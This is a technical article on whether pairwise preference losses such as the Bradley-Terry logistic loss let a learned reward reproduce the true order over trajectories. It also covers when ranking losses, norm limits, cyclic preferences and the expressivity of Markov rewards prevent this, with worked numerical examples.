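# Whether pairwise preference losses reproduce a total order over trajectories, and how ranking losses compare

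## Trajectories, returns and comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Someone has to supply the reward, and writing it by hand is slow. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked eleven practitioners to tune the eight weights in the reward for a simulated lunar lander. The participants changed the weights more than forty times on average.

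Preference-based reinforcement learning instead fits a reward function to many human choices between two pieces of behaviour, then trains the agent on that reward. Developers of large language models use the same method, where raters choose the better of two answers to a prompt and a reward model learns from their choices to score answers. Each comparison covers only two items, but the reward function has to score everything the agent might do, so it may not rank the full range of behaviour correctly.

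### Rewards, trajectories and policies

A reward function assigns a number to each step an agent takes, based on the state of its surroundings and the action it chooses (in some definitions, also the next state). Suppose a robot carries a cup of water across a room to a table. It loses 1 point for each step and 3 for spilling the water, and gains 5 for reaching the table. A trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions from start to finish, and its return is the sum of the rewards along it.

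| Trajectory | Rewards, step by step | Return | Return with discount 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: straight across, no spill | −1, +4 | 3 | 1 |
| B: the long way round, no spill | −1, −1, −1, +4 | 1 | −1.25 |
| C: straight across, spill at the last step | −1, +1 | 0 | −0.5 |

The last column uses a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less by multiplying the reward at step t, counting from zero, by γ^t. Discounting can change which trajectory is better. The detour B has a higher undiscounted return than the spill C, but a lower return when γ = 0.5 because its reward comes so late. Returns below are undiscounted unless the text gives a discount factor.

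A segment is a series of consecutive steps in a trajectory. For instance, the first two steps of B form a segment with a return of −2. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state, and the goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return. If the robot spills half the time when it walks straight across, the policy of walking straight across produces A and C equally often and has an expected return of 1.5.

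For a language model, a trajectory is a prompt and its answer. The reward is usually a single score for the prompt and answer together (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*).

### The order that a reward induces

A total order ranks a set so that, of any two members, one is above the other. It has no cycles, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. Returns are numbers, so sorting trajectories by return gives such an order as long as no two trajectories have the same return. In the example, the true reward gives the order A, B, C. Because a strict total order doesn't allow ties, the true returns here are all different except where the text allows ties.

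Many rewards induce the same order over trajectories. Doubling every reward in the example doubles every return but leaves the ranking unchanged. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that if two rewards produce the same preferences over trajectories, preference data cannot distinguish them. Error-free comparisons therefore cannot recover the true reward's exact values, so the natural goal is to recover its order.

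Adding a constant bonus to every step can change the order unless all trajectories have the same length. In the example, adding 2 points to every step changes the returns to 7 for A, 9 for B and 4 for C, so the detour now comes first simply because it is longer. Unequal lengths also cause a problem in practice, because the timing of an episode's end can reveal information about the reward. For that reason, the open-source code in imitation's *Preference Comparisons* stops with an error by default when trajectories differ in length.

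### From a comparison to a loss

Raters are not perfectly consistent, so the standard method treats a preference as a matter of probability. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is

P(A ≻ B) = exp G(A) / (exp G(A) + exp G(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(G(A) − G(B)))),

where G is the return. The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference in returns, and only that difference matters. A gap of zero gives even odds. In the example G(A) − G(B) = 2, so the model predicts that raters choose A about 88% of the time and B the other 12%.

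Learning runs the formula in the other direction. The returns now come from a reward function with adjustable parameters, and training adjusts them to make the observed choices as probable as possible. The usual loss, which goes by the names logistic loss and cross-entropy loss, is

L = −Σ [ y log P(A ≻ B) + (1 − y) log P(B ≻ A) ],

summed over all compared pairs, with y = 1 if the rater chose the first trajectory and y = 0 if the rater chose the second. Suppose a rater chose A. If the learned returns put A ahead by 2, the pair contributes −log 0.88, or about 0.13. Had the rater chosen B, the same returns would have cost 2.13.

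If the learned reward puts A ahead by only 0.5, the order is still right, but the loss for the pair is 0.47. At a gap of 5, the loss is below 0.01. The loss keeps falling long after the two trajectories are in the right order, and never quite reaches zero. It measures how confidently the reward predicts the choice, and the correct order is a by-product of reducing it.

### Where the method came from

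Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) traced his interest to taste tests, in which judges tire less if they sample few items at a time. In one of the 1952 examples, two tasters compared roast pork from hogs on three diets, five times for each pair of diets. The tasters disagreed badly, with one choosing the first diet in one of its ten comparisons and the other choosing it in seven. Their pooled counts ranked the second diet best, then the third, then the first, an order that neither taster's own counts show. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that Ernst Zermelo had already devised the formula for chess in the 1920s, and that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently.

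*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) extended the model to agents built on neural networks. Raters compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, and a network learned a reward from their choices while the agent trained on that reward. Raters could also call two clips equally good, which the loss treats as y = 0.5, or impossible to compare, which excluded the pair from the data. Muslimani and colleagues report that most later work in the field follows this framework closely.

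*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) started from a ranked list instead. Its method, T-REX, takes demonstrations sorted from worst to best and trains on pairs of them with the logistic loss, which turns reward learning into two-way classification. The lists were short, and the smallest one for a simulated running robot held nine demonstrations, which make only 36 pairs. To get more examples, Brown and colleagues cut random 50-step segments from 1,000-step demonstrations and gave each pair of segments the label of the demonstrations it came from. Agents trained on the resulting rewards often scored more than twice as high as the best demonstration.

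Brown and colleagues acknowledge that labels inherited from full trajectories can be wrong for segments. In the example of the robot with the cup, B is a better trajectory than C, but the first two steps of B have a return of −2 and the two steps of C have a return of 0. The inherited label would therefore train the reward to put these two segments in the wrong order.

The formula also assumes that people judge a segment by the sum of the rewards inside it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. In their example, one segment shows a car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first has the higher sum, because only the second contains a penalty, yet most people would surely prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to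 regret, meaning how far the choices in a segment fall short of the best available ones. In their grid-world driving task, this model predicted human choices better. The two models coincide when trajectories start in the same state and run to the end, provided that actions have certain outcomes, so they differ mainly on short segments and where chance affects the outcomes.

### Measuring whether the order is right

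A learned reward is order-correct on a set of trajectories if, in every pair, it gives the higher return to the trajectory that is truly better. The learned returns don't have to be close to the true ones. Suppose trajectories A, B and C have true returns of 3, 1 and 0. Learned returns of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 are order-correct. Learned returns of 3, 0.9 and 1 are much closer to the true values overall, but they are not order-correct because they rank C above B.

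This definition refers to the true reward, which nobody observes outside an experiment. Muslimani and colleagues therefore use a version that can be checked against data, calling a reward "human-aligned" if it agrees with the label on every compared pair. The two definitions are equivalent if the labels are correct and cover every pair. If some labels are wrong, or too few pairs are labeled, a human-aligned reward can still rank trajectories differently from the true reward.

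Two scores measure how closely a reward reproduces the order over trajectories. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the reward puts in the right order. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, and runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for perfect agreement. If there are no ties, either score can be calculated from the other. An accuracy of a leaves a share of 1 − a in the wrong order, so tau = a − (1 − a) = 2a − 1, and a = (1 + tau)/2.

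The formula linking accuracy to the simple tau fails when there are ties. A reward that gives every trajectory the same return orders no pair correctly, so its accuracy is 0. It also orders no pair wrongly, so the simple tau is 0, for which the formula would give an accuracy of one half. A variant called tau-b adjusts for ties, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), applies it to human preferences.

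A reward with high pairwise accuracy can still put many pairs of trajectories in the wrong order. A hundred trajectories form 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs, so a reward with 95% accuracy, or a tau of 0.9, gets about 248 of them wrong. If these errors are all swaps between near neighbours, the ranking is less precise but still usable. But moving the worst trajectory to the top of a perfect ranking reverses only the 99 pairs that contain it, which leaves accuracy at 98%. An agent that searches for the highest return would then pursue the worst trajectory.

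### The question, and where the order can be lost

If a reward function is trained on labelled pairs from a set of trajectories, is it order-correct on the whole set, including the pairs that nobody compared? We assume that the trajectories' true returns all differ, that the loss is a sum over the labelled pairs, and that training drives this loss as low as the available class of reward functions allows.

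Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, ask the stricter question of whether the loss itself is complete and minimal, meaning that all the rewards that respect the given order minimise it and no others do. A loss could fail this test by favouring some order-correct rewards over others, which may do no harm, or by also reaching its minimum at rewards that get the order wrong.

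The order can be lost before training begins. The class of rewards may be too narrow. If the robot's reward can depend only on its position, A and C must tie because they pass through the same places, whatever the raters say. The comparisons may also leave a gap. If raters compare only A with B and A with C, and prefer A both times, their answers don't show how B and C rank. A model can sometimes fill such a gap. In a taste test of four versions of a product that Bradley analysed, no taster compared the third version with the fourth, but the model still ranked them using their results against the first two. Raters also make mistakes and, like the pork tasters, disagree. Christiano and colleagues built a 10% chance of a random answer into their model because they expected some mistakes however large the difference between two clips.

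The loss itself can also pick the wrong order, even when every pair is labelled correctly. Suppose the class contains only two rewards. The first gives A, B and C returns of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, which is the correct order with small margins. The second gives them 4, 0 and 0.1, which reverses B and C. The logistic loss summed over the three pairs is 1.89 for the first reward and 0.78 for the second, so training would choose the second. Its large margins on two pairs lower the loss by more than its small error on the third raises it. A richer class would remove the conflict because it would also contain rewards with the correct order and wide margins. Some other proposed losses count misordered pairs more directly, and others, such as the Plackett-Luce loss, score a ranking of three or more trajectories at once.

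## When correct comparisons of every pair reproduce the order

Suppose raters compare every pair of trajectories and never make a mistake. A trajectory's place in the true order is one plus the number of trajectories that beat it, so the winners of all the pairs determine the whole ranking. Likewise, its place by learned return is one plus the number of trajectories with a higher learned return. If the learned reward orders every pair correctly, these two counts agree for every trajectory, so the reward reproduces the entire order.

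Three trajectories form three pairs, so there are eight possible sets of answers. Six give a ranking, and the other two form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Neither correct labels nor learned returns can form a cycle, so any mistake in the learned order must come from the class of rewards, the loss or the training.

Mandi, Bucarey and colleagues (2022) use a small example in *Decision-Focused Learning* to show that training on the order has an advantage over fitting the values. A program predicts the costs of four options and picks the cheapest. The true costs are −5, −3, 0 and 2. One set of predictions, −11, −6, 0 and 5, keeps the order, while another, 1, 0, 0 and −1, gives the most expensive option the lowest predicted cost. Both sets have a total squared error of 54. A pairwise loss that compares the best option with each of the others is 0 for the first set and 4 for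 the second.

### A loss below log 2 certifies the order

For a correctly labelled pair, let d be the learned return of the better trajectory minus that of the worse one. The pair adds log(1 + e^(−d)) to the logistic loss. This term equals log 2, or about 0.693, when the two returns are equal (d = 0), and it is larger when the learned reward ranks the worse trajectory higher (d < 0).

Every pair adds a positive amount to the total loss, so if the total is below log 2, each pair's loss is also below log 2. Every d is then positive and the reward is order-correct. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) uses the same threshold for classifiers, where a summed loss below log 2 guarantees 100% accuracy on the training data.

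When the summed loss L is higher, at most L/log 2 pairs can be tied or misordered, because each such pair adds at least log 2 to the loss. Training software often reports the average loss per pair, and the threshold is much lower on that scale. For the 4,950 pairs of a hundred trajectories, the average has to fall below 0.693/4,950, or about 0.00014, to guarantee the order. An average of 0.1 guarantees only that at least 85% of the pairs are ordered correctly.

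A high loss, on the other hand, doesn't show that the order is wrong. All the learned returns in this table put the robot's trajectories A, B and C in the right order:

| Learned returns of A, B and C | Summed loss | Below log 2? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.99 | no |
| 3, 1, 0 | 0.49 | yes |
| 6, 2, 0 | 0.15 | yes |
| 30, 10, 0 | 0.00005 | yes |

The rows differ only in scale. Multiplying a reward that orders the trajectories correctly by a large enough number always brings the loss below log 2. With 4,950 pairs, a gap of about 8.9 between the two closest rewards is enough.

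### Why the loss reaches zero only in the limit

The table could continue indefinitely, since e^(−d) shrinks as d grows but is positive for every finite d. The logistic loss therefore has no minimiser here and is not complete in the sense of Kharyal and colleagues.

Other pairwise losses can reach zero with finite rewards. Mandi and colleagues use one that is zero for a pair once the better option leads by a chosen margin ν, and otherwise equals the shortfall. A tied or misordered pair adds at least ν to the sum, so a sum below ν likewise guarantees the correct order. However, a reward that orders every pair correctly still has a positive loss if any gap is smaller than ν.

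If raters always choose the better trajectory, the true probability of that choice is 1, which the Bradley-Terry formula approaches as the scale of the scores grows but never equals. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the loss recovers the true preference probabilities on the compared pairs when some Bradley-Terry score can express them. Error-free labels narrowly fail this condition. Noisy labels can satisfy it and give the loss a minimum at finite scores, but they introduce other problems.

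With a linear reward, a trajectory's return is a weighted sum of its features, the numbers that describe it. Subtracting the worse trajectory's features from the better one's gives a difference vector for each pair, and the reward orders the pair correctly if the weighted sum of that vector's entries is positive. Learning from comparisons is then ordinary logistic regression on the difference vectors, so a theorem about classification describes what training does when every comparison is correct.

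Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, analyse gradient descent on this kind of problem when some choice of weights gets every example right. Gradient descent repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. With small enough steps, the loss tends to zero from any starting point, while the norm of the weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) grows without limit. The loss therefore drops below log 2 after a finite number of steps, and the order is correct from then on. So for a linear reward, correct labels on every pair reproduce the order if some weights can express it, nothing limits the size of the weights, and training runs long enough.

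Training long enough can take a very large number of steps. Soudry and colleagues show that after t steps the loss has fallen roughly as 1/t, but the norm has grown only as log t. Doubling the norm reached after t steps therefore takes about t² steps in total. Meanwhile, the weights turn towards the direction with the largest margin, which is the direction that makes the smallest gap as large as possible for a given norm. This direction is useful for ranking because the pair with the smallest gap is most at risk of reversal. However, the distance between the weights' direction and this one shrinks only at a rate of about 1/log t.

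Lyu and Li extend much of this to neural networks in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies every output by a fixed power of that constant. Many standard networks qualify if they have no bias terms. Once the summed loss is below the threshold, a smoothed version of the margin, adjusted for the size of the parameters, never decreases. The theorem assumes that training gets the loss below the threshold. In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, the adjusted margin reached about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data with a fixed step size. It reached about 0.0012 when they increased the step size as the loss shrank.

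### Three trajectories and a limit on the scale

In practice, training rarely lets the scale grow freely, and a limit on it can put the order wrong. Take three trajectories with two features each:

a = (0, 0), b = (−0.1, 0.05), c = (0.9, 0.05).

In the true order, c is best, b is second and a is worst. The reward is linear with weights (w₁, w₂), so the gaps that should be positive are −0.1w₁ + 0.05w₂ for b over a, 0.9w₁ + 0.05w₂ for c over a, and w₁ for c over b. The reward reproduces this order whenever w₁ is positive and w₂ is more than twice w₁.

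Suppose the norm of the weights can be at most 1. The weights (1, 0) give a, b and c returns of 0, −0.1 and 0.9, which wrongly puts b below a. Their loss is 0.74 + 0.34 + 0.31, or about 1.40. Getting the order right requires putting most of the weight on the second feature, which shrinks the lead of c. At the weights (0.45, 0.89), a and b tie, c leads both by 0.45, and the loss is about 1.68. Weights within the limit that give the correct order can approach this loss, but theirs is always higher. Minimizing the loss therefore produces a reward with the wrong order.

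Loosening the limit changes the result. The table shows the weights with the lowest loss for four limits. The return of *a* is always 0.

| Largest norm allowed | Best weights | Return of b | Return of c | Loss | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1.00, 0.09) | −0.10 | 0.90 | 1.40 | a above b |
| 5 | (3.22, 3.83) | −0.13 | 3.09 | 0.84 | a above b |
| 10 | (3.44, 9.39) | 0.13 | 3.56 | 0.692 | correct |
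| 100 | (6.6, 99.8) | 4.33 | 10.93 | 0.01 | correct |

The order becomes correct at a norm of about 7.5. At smaller norms, widening the lead of c lowers the loss more than correcting the order of b and a would. At larger norms, c is already so far ahead that widening its lead barely lowers the loss, and the one misordered pair makes up most of the loss, so the weights shift towards the second feature. Between norms of 7.5 and about 10, the order is right but the loss is still above log 2, so the certificate doesn't yet apply.

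Weight decay imposes such a limit indirectly by adding a penalty on the squared norm. If the penalty in this example is λ/2 times the squared norm, any λ above about 0.004 leaves a and b in the wrong order. Soudry and colleagues note that as such a penalty shrinks to zero, the best weights approach the maximum-margin direction, which orders every pair correctly if any direction does. If the penalty stays above zero, the best weights generally point in a different direction.

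Developers do have a reason to limit the scale. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a common failure in which the predicted probabilities drift to 1 and the reward model overfits. It adds a penalty that guarantees a finite optimum. But a finite optimum can still have the wrong order, as the first two rows of the table show.

A designer can also bound the returns directly, which can produce ties even when the reward model is flexible enough to score each trajectory separately. Suppose four trajectories can each receive any return between 0 and 1, and all six pairs have correct labels. Returns of 1, 1, 0 and 0 minimize the loss, so the best two trajectories tie, as do the worst two. The total loss is 2.64, compared with 2.76 for the evenly spaced returns 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Lowering the second trajectory's return would separate it from the first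 but bring it closer to the two below it, and the loss on those two pairs would rise by more than the loss on the first pair would fall. The ties disappear once the permitted range is wider than log 3, or about 1.1. With a range of 1, the loss on each pair is at least 0.31, so the total loss over three or more pairs can never fall below log 2.

Stopping early has a similar effect, because gradient descent reaches large weights slowly. In the three-trajectory example, training from zero weights with a step size of 1 at first changes almost only the first feature's weight. The loss falls from 2.08 to about 0.94 in the first 20 steps and then flattens out, with a still ranked above b. The two change places only after about 250 steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this late phase in general terms, as one in which the norm grows while the direction slowly rotates.

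*Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) proves that the learned direction partly aligns with the maximum-margin direction early in training. The proof is for the exponential loss, which is closely related to the logistic loss. It measures alignment by the cosine of the angle between the two directions and typically covers cosines up to about the square root of the margin. In the three-trajectory example, the margin is 0.045 and its square root is 0.21, but every direction that gives the correct order has a cosine above 0.91. The early alignment that Bao proves is therefore too weak to guarantee the correct order of a and b.

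### Pairs that lie close together

The problem in the example comes from a and b, whose features are only 0.11 apart. Weights with a norm of at most 1 cannot separate their returns by more than 0.11. Reversing a pair whose returns differ by d raises the logistic loss by d, since log(1 + e^d) − log(1 + e^(−d)) = d. If the features of a and b were 0.001 apart, reversing them would add at most 0.001 to the loss.

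*Ranking with Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) generalizes this observation to reward classes in which nearby inputs must receive nearby scores, including linear functions and neural networks with limits on their weights. For such a class, a pairwise loss very close to its minimum gives no guarantee about the share of misordered pairs, even when every label is correct. The data might consist mainly of pairs whose two inputs are very close together, so that the right and wrong orders give almost the same loss. The theorem describes the worst case over all possible data, so a particular dataset with well-separated pairs can do much better. It concerns only how close the loss is to its minimum for the class, so a summed loss below log 2 still guarantees the correct order.

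As a remedy, Mao and colleagues let the ranker decline to judge close pairs for a fixed penalty. They tested this on small photographs ranked by category number, where a network trained with the exponential loss misordered 8.33% of pairs. When the ranker declined the closer pairs, with each counted as a tenth of an error, the total error fell only to 8.25%. With a wider cut-off it rose to 8.54%, so the experiment is weak evidence for the remedy.

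Close pairs also tend to produce smaller updates during training. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2025) studies reward models built on language models, which turn each answer into a vector and compute its score from that vector. The update from a pair grows with both the prediction error and the distance between the two vectors. Two computer programs that differ in one faulty line have similar vectors, so they produce a small update even if the model scores the faulty one higher. A refusal and a harmful answer have vectors that are far apart, so they produce a large update.

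Xie and colleagues therefore divide each pair's loss by the distance between its vectors, measured against a running average. They tested two language models on two sets of 80,000 comparisons. In all four combinations, accuracy on the reasoning pairs of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, rose by 3 to 8 percentage points. Average accuracy across categories rose by 1 to 2 points. Two methods that restrain the scale did not produce gains this large. Label smoothing, which trains towards a probability slightly below 1, lowered reasoning accuracy from 75.4% to 72.3% for one model and raised it from 71.7% to 72.5% for the other. A penalty on extreme rewards, tried only on the first model, gave 74.4%. The comparisons contain noisy labels, so the gains might differ with perfect ones.

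In the three-trajectory example with perfect labels, one such correction is to divide each pair's loss by the distance between its features, which gives the pair of a and b about nine times as much weight as the pair of b and c. The best fit then gets the order right at a norm of about 2.1 instead of 7.5. With the norm held to 1, it still wrongly puts a above b.

### A reward model with labels from the true reward

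Rewarding DINO (2026), a reward model for robot arms, comes close to the case of error-free labels. It scores camera images against a written instruction. Its training labels come from the programmed rewards of 24 simulated tasks, so they contain no human error. However, training covers only a sample of moments from the tasks, and the model ranks single moments by reward, whereas the preceding examples rank whole trajectories by return.

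The model orders 93% of pairs correctly on the tasks from its training set. A harder test ranks consecutive moments within one trajectory, which tend to have similar rewards, and scores the ranking with Kendall's tau. The average tau is 0.82. On trajectories from an expert policy it is 0.94, which corresponds to 97% of pairs in the right order if there are no ties. The test used as many trajectories of random actions as expert ones, ten of each per task, which implies a tau of about 0.70 on the random ones, or 85% of pairs. Rewards stay low throughout a random trajectory, so the model has to detect much smaller differences. An agent that learns from scratch begins with random behaviour, so the ranking is least reliable at the start of its training.

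The model does worse on a task it was not trained on. After training on opening a drawer, it orders only 51% of pairs correctly for closing one, and tau falls to 0.47, though tau is 0.72 on expert trajectories alone. The true reward for closing the drawer is nearly all-or-nothing, so almost every moment of a random trajectory has a reward of zero, but the model gives these moments varying scores. Its loss is undefined for pairs with equal rewards, so it never trains on ties.

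## Orders that sums of rewards cannot represent

The guarantees for error-free comparisons all require that some reward in the class puts every compared pair in the right order. If no reward does, then more labels, longer training, or a different pairwise or listwise loss cannot produce the right order, because training only selects among the rewards in the class.

### Preferences that form a cycle

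Suppose a rater compares three answers from a language model in pairs and always picks the one that is better on two of three criteria. The table shows how the answers rank on each criterion.

| Answer | Accuracy | Brevity | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| b | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| c | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

If a rater picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, no numerical scores fit all three choices, because scores cannot form a cycle. With one label per pair, the logistic loss is lowest when all three answers have the same score, where it equals 3 log 2, or about 2.08. A loss that counts misordered pairs does not distinguish between the three rankings that get only one pair wrong. Asking for a ranked list hides the cycle, since the rater has to drop one of the three preferences to write the list.

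A milder inconsistency does less harm. A rater who misses small differences might call A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefer A to C. If the loss treats ties as y = 0.5, the best fit puts A about 0.76 above B and B about 0.76 above C, which is a sensible order.

Researchers disagree about whether a strict cycle must be a mistake. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) hold in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences. Baumann (2022) argues in *Rational Intransitive Preferences* that rationality rules out cycles only in some cases. If cycles come from mistakes, a true order may still exist, and Nishimura (2018) proposes a rule in *The transitive core* for inferring true preferences from such choices. If the cycles are genuine, no total order exists to reproduce. Chau, Gonzalez and Sejdinovic (2022) drop the single score per item in *Learning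 Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* so that their model can fit cycles, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning still needs a single number to maximize.

### Doing the same thing twice

A sum of rewards can also fail to express an order that has no cycles. Take an environment with one state and two actions, A and B, and trajectories of two steps. Doing the same thing twice is better, so AA beats AB, and BB beats BA. With a discount factor γ, the first preference requires

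r(A) + γ r(A) > r(A) + γ r(B),

which means r(A) > r(B) for any positive γ. The second requires r(B) + γ r(B) > r(B) + γ r(A), which means r(B) > r(A). No reward can satisfy both.

Now suppose raters compare both AA and BB with both AB and BA, and always prefer the repeated action. Let d = r(A) − r(B). Without discounting, AA leads each mixed trajectory by d and BB leads each by −d, so the logistic loss is

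2 log(1 + e^(−d)) + 2 log(1 + e^d).

The loss is lowest at d = 0, where it equals 4 log 2 (about 2.77) and all four trajectories tie. Any other d orders two of the four pairs correctly but gives a higher loss, such as 3.25 at d = 1.

Training on a full ranking doesn't recover the order either. Suppose the ranking is AA, BB, AB, BA, and training uses the Plackett-Luce loss, which treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining item. The best fit puts AA 0.48 above the two mixed trajectories and BB 0.48 below them, so BB comes last when it should be second.

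The problem disappears if the state also records the previous action. The reward can then be 1 for repeating an action and 0 otherwise, which gives AA and BB a return of 1 and the others 0. Four trajectories have 24 possible strict orders, and the number that a reward can express depends on the information it uses:

| What the reward can depend on | Adjustable numbers | Orders it can express |
|---|---|---|
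| The action | 2 | 2 |
| The action and the step number | 4 | 8 |
| The action and the previous action | 6 | 24 |

The first row assumes a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. The only possible strict orders are then AA > AB > BA > BB and its reverse. Without discounting, AB and BA always tie, so no sum of rewards can represent a strict order of all four.

### Which orders a reward can express

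Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some environments have orderings of trajectories that no Markov reward's discounted returns can match. A Markov reward is the standard kind, which depends only on the current step. The orderings they consider are over equally long trajectories from one start state and may be partial, meaning they can leave some pairs unranked.

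Their counterexample reverses the one above. The agent passes through two states, and the good trajectories take each action exactly once. The reward now has four adjustable numbers, one for each action in each state, but it still cannot represent this order. Together, the two good trajectories contain the same four steps as the two bad ones, at the same times. The two pairs therefore have the same total return at any discount, so the good trajectories cannot both have higher returns than the bad ones.

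Abel and colleagues also show how to check whether rewards can represent a given ordering. A trajectory's return is a weighted sum of the rewards for each state and action, so every comparison is a linear inequality in those rewards. Linear programming can find rewards that satisfy every inequality by some margin ε > 0, or show that none exist, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. In the example of doing the same thing twice, the inequalities are r(A) − r(B) ≥ ε and r(B) − r(A) ≥ ε. Adding them gives 0 ≥ 2ε, so no positive margin is possible.

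A table of rewards is a linear reward whose features count how often each action occurs in each state. The program therefore checks the condition that Soudry and colleagues' theorem requires for training to reach the correct order. In a small environment, a developer could run this check on the labels before training.

By Gordan's theorem, a standard result on linear inequalities, sums of rewards fail to represent an order exactly when some of its comparisons can be given positive weights that make the discounted amount of every step the same on the winning and losing sides. For example, they cannot rank both AA and BB above AB and BA, because each pair contains two As and two Bs, one of each in each position. A cycle fails for the same reason, since each trajectory in it wins once and loses once.

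It is less clear how common such failures are in practice. Abel and colleagues sampled 200 random tasks per setting in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some tasks had no Markov reward that could express them. However, these tasks specified sets of acceptable policies, and the experiment did not cover orders over trajectories.

Later papers give general conditions for preferences that also cover lotteries, or gambles between trajectories. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) start from the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which imply that each trajectory can be given a score such that lotteries are ranked by their average score. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that this score is an undiscounted sum of rewards if and only if the preferences also satisfy additivity, which roughly requires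 that the start of a trajectory has no effect on how much better one continuation is than another.

Memorylessness is a weaker condition, under which the start of a trajectory never changes which continuation is better. A preference for doing the same thing twice violates even this condition, because the better second action depends on the first. Even a memoryless order may not be representable by a sum of rewards. Suppose action X earns 1, while Y earns 0 but triples the value of whatever follows. X alone beats Y alone, but if the next action is worth 1, X leads to a total of 2 and Y to a total of 3. With a sum of rewards, adding the same step to both could not reverse their order.

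Bowling and colleagues allow the discount to vary from step to step. Their extra axiom requires that placing the same step before two histories multiplies the strength of preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1. The factor cannot be negative, so an earlier step cannot reverse a preference as it does in Abel and colleagues' counterexample. Bowling and colleagues prove that this axiom and the original four are necessary and sufficient for a Markov reward. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) present this theorem and the 2021 theorem as the main results in the area, and expect that there are other ways of linking rewards to preferences still to explore.

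One of the four axioms, continuity, rules out goals that take absolute priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) drops this axiom and identifies a condition under which a reward needs two numbers, with the second used only to break ties in the first. For example, avoiding spills might matter more than any gain in speed. For a finite list of trajectories whose outcomes are certain, a single reward with a large enough penalty for spilling still gives the right order. Any finite penalty fails for lotteries, because it makes a small enough chance of a spill worth taking to save time.

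### Adding memory to the reward

If the reward can depend on the whole history, sums of rewards can represent any order without cycles. Each complete trajectory gets a score that matches the order. The empty history gets a score of 0, and every other partial history can have any score. The reward for a step is the score after it minus the score before it, so without discounting, the rewards add up to the score of the complete trajectory. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses this construction for language models, where the state can include all the text so far. A reward model that scores whole answers can therefore express any order over them without cycles, if it can distinguish the answers and is flexible enough.

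In the environment with one state and two actions, a reward based on the action alone has two adjustable numbers, while a reward based on the full history has 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 for trajectories of ten steps. Comparing a few trajectories provides little information about most of these numbers unless the model generalizes.

Other methods try to learn only the memory that the reward depends on. In *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, Hyde and Santos (2024) learn a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks which relevant events have happened. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) add a hidden state to the reward model so that the reward for one step can depend on earlier steps.

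### Labels that follow regret

If people judge by regret, as Knox and colleagues propose, a per-step function can still fit their labels perfectly, because regret is also a sum over steps. But the function learned in training is then not the reward.

Let V*(s) be the highest expected return available from state s onwards. When actions have certain outcomes, the regret of a segment is

V*(start) − (sum of rewards in the segment + V*(end)).

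Regret measures how much return the choices in a segment gave up. In the regret model, the chance of preferring one segment to another is the logistic function of the second segment's regret minus the first's. For example, if each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a return of −2, so the return model predicts even odds. Their regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that raters prefer the steps towards the goal about 98% of the time.

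The two models also give different results for the robot with the cup. If the robot's own choices decide whether it spills, V* is 3 both at the start and two steps into the detour B. The first two steps of B then have a regret of 3 − (−2 + 3) = 2, while the spill C has a regret of 3. The label that this segment inherits from the full trajectory B is therefore correct when segments are compared by regret, although it was wrong when they were compared by return.

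When outcomes depend on chance, the model scores each action by its expected result rather than its actual one. If a lottery ticket costs more than it pays on average, buying one has positive regret even when the ticket wins.

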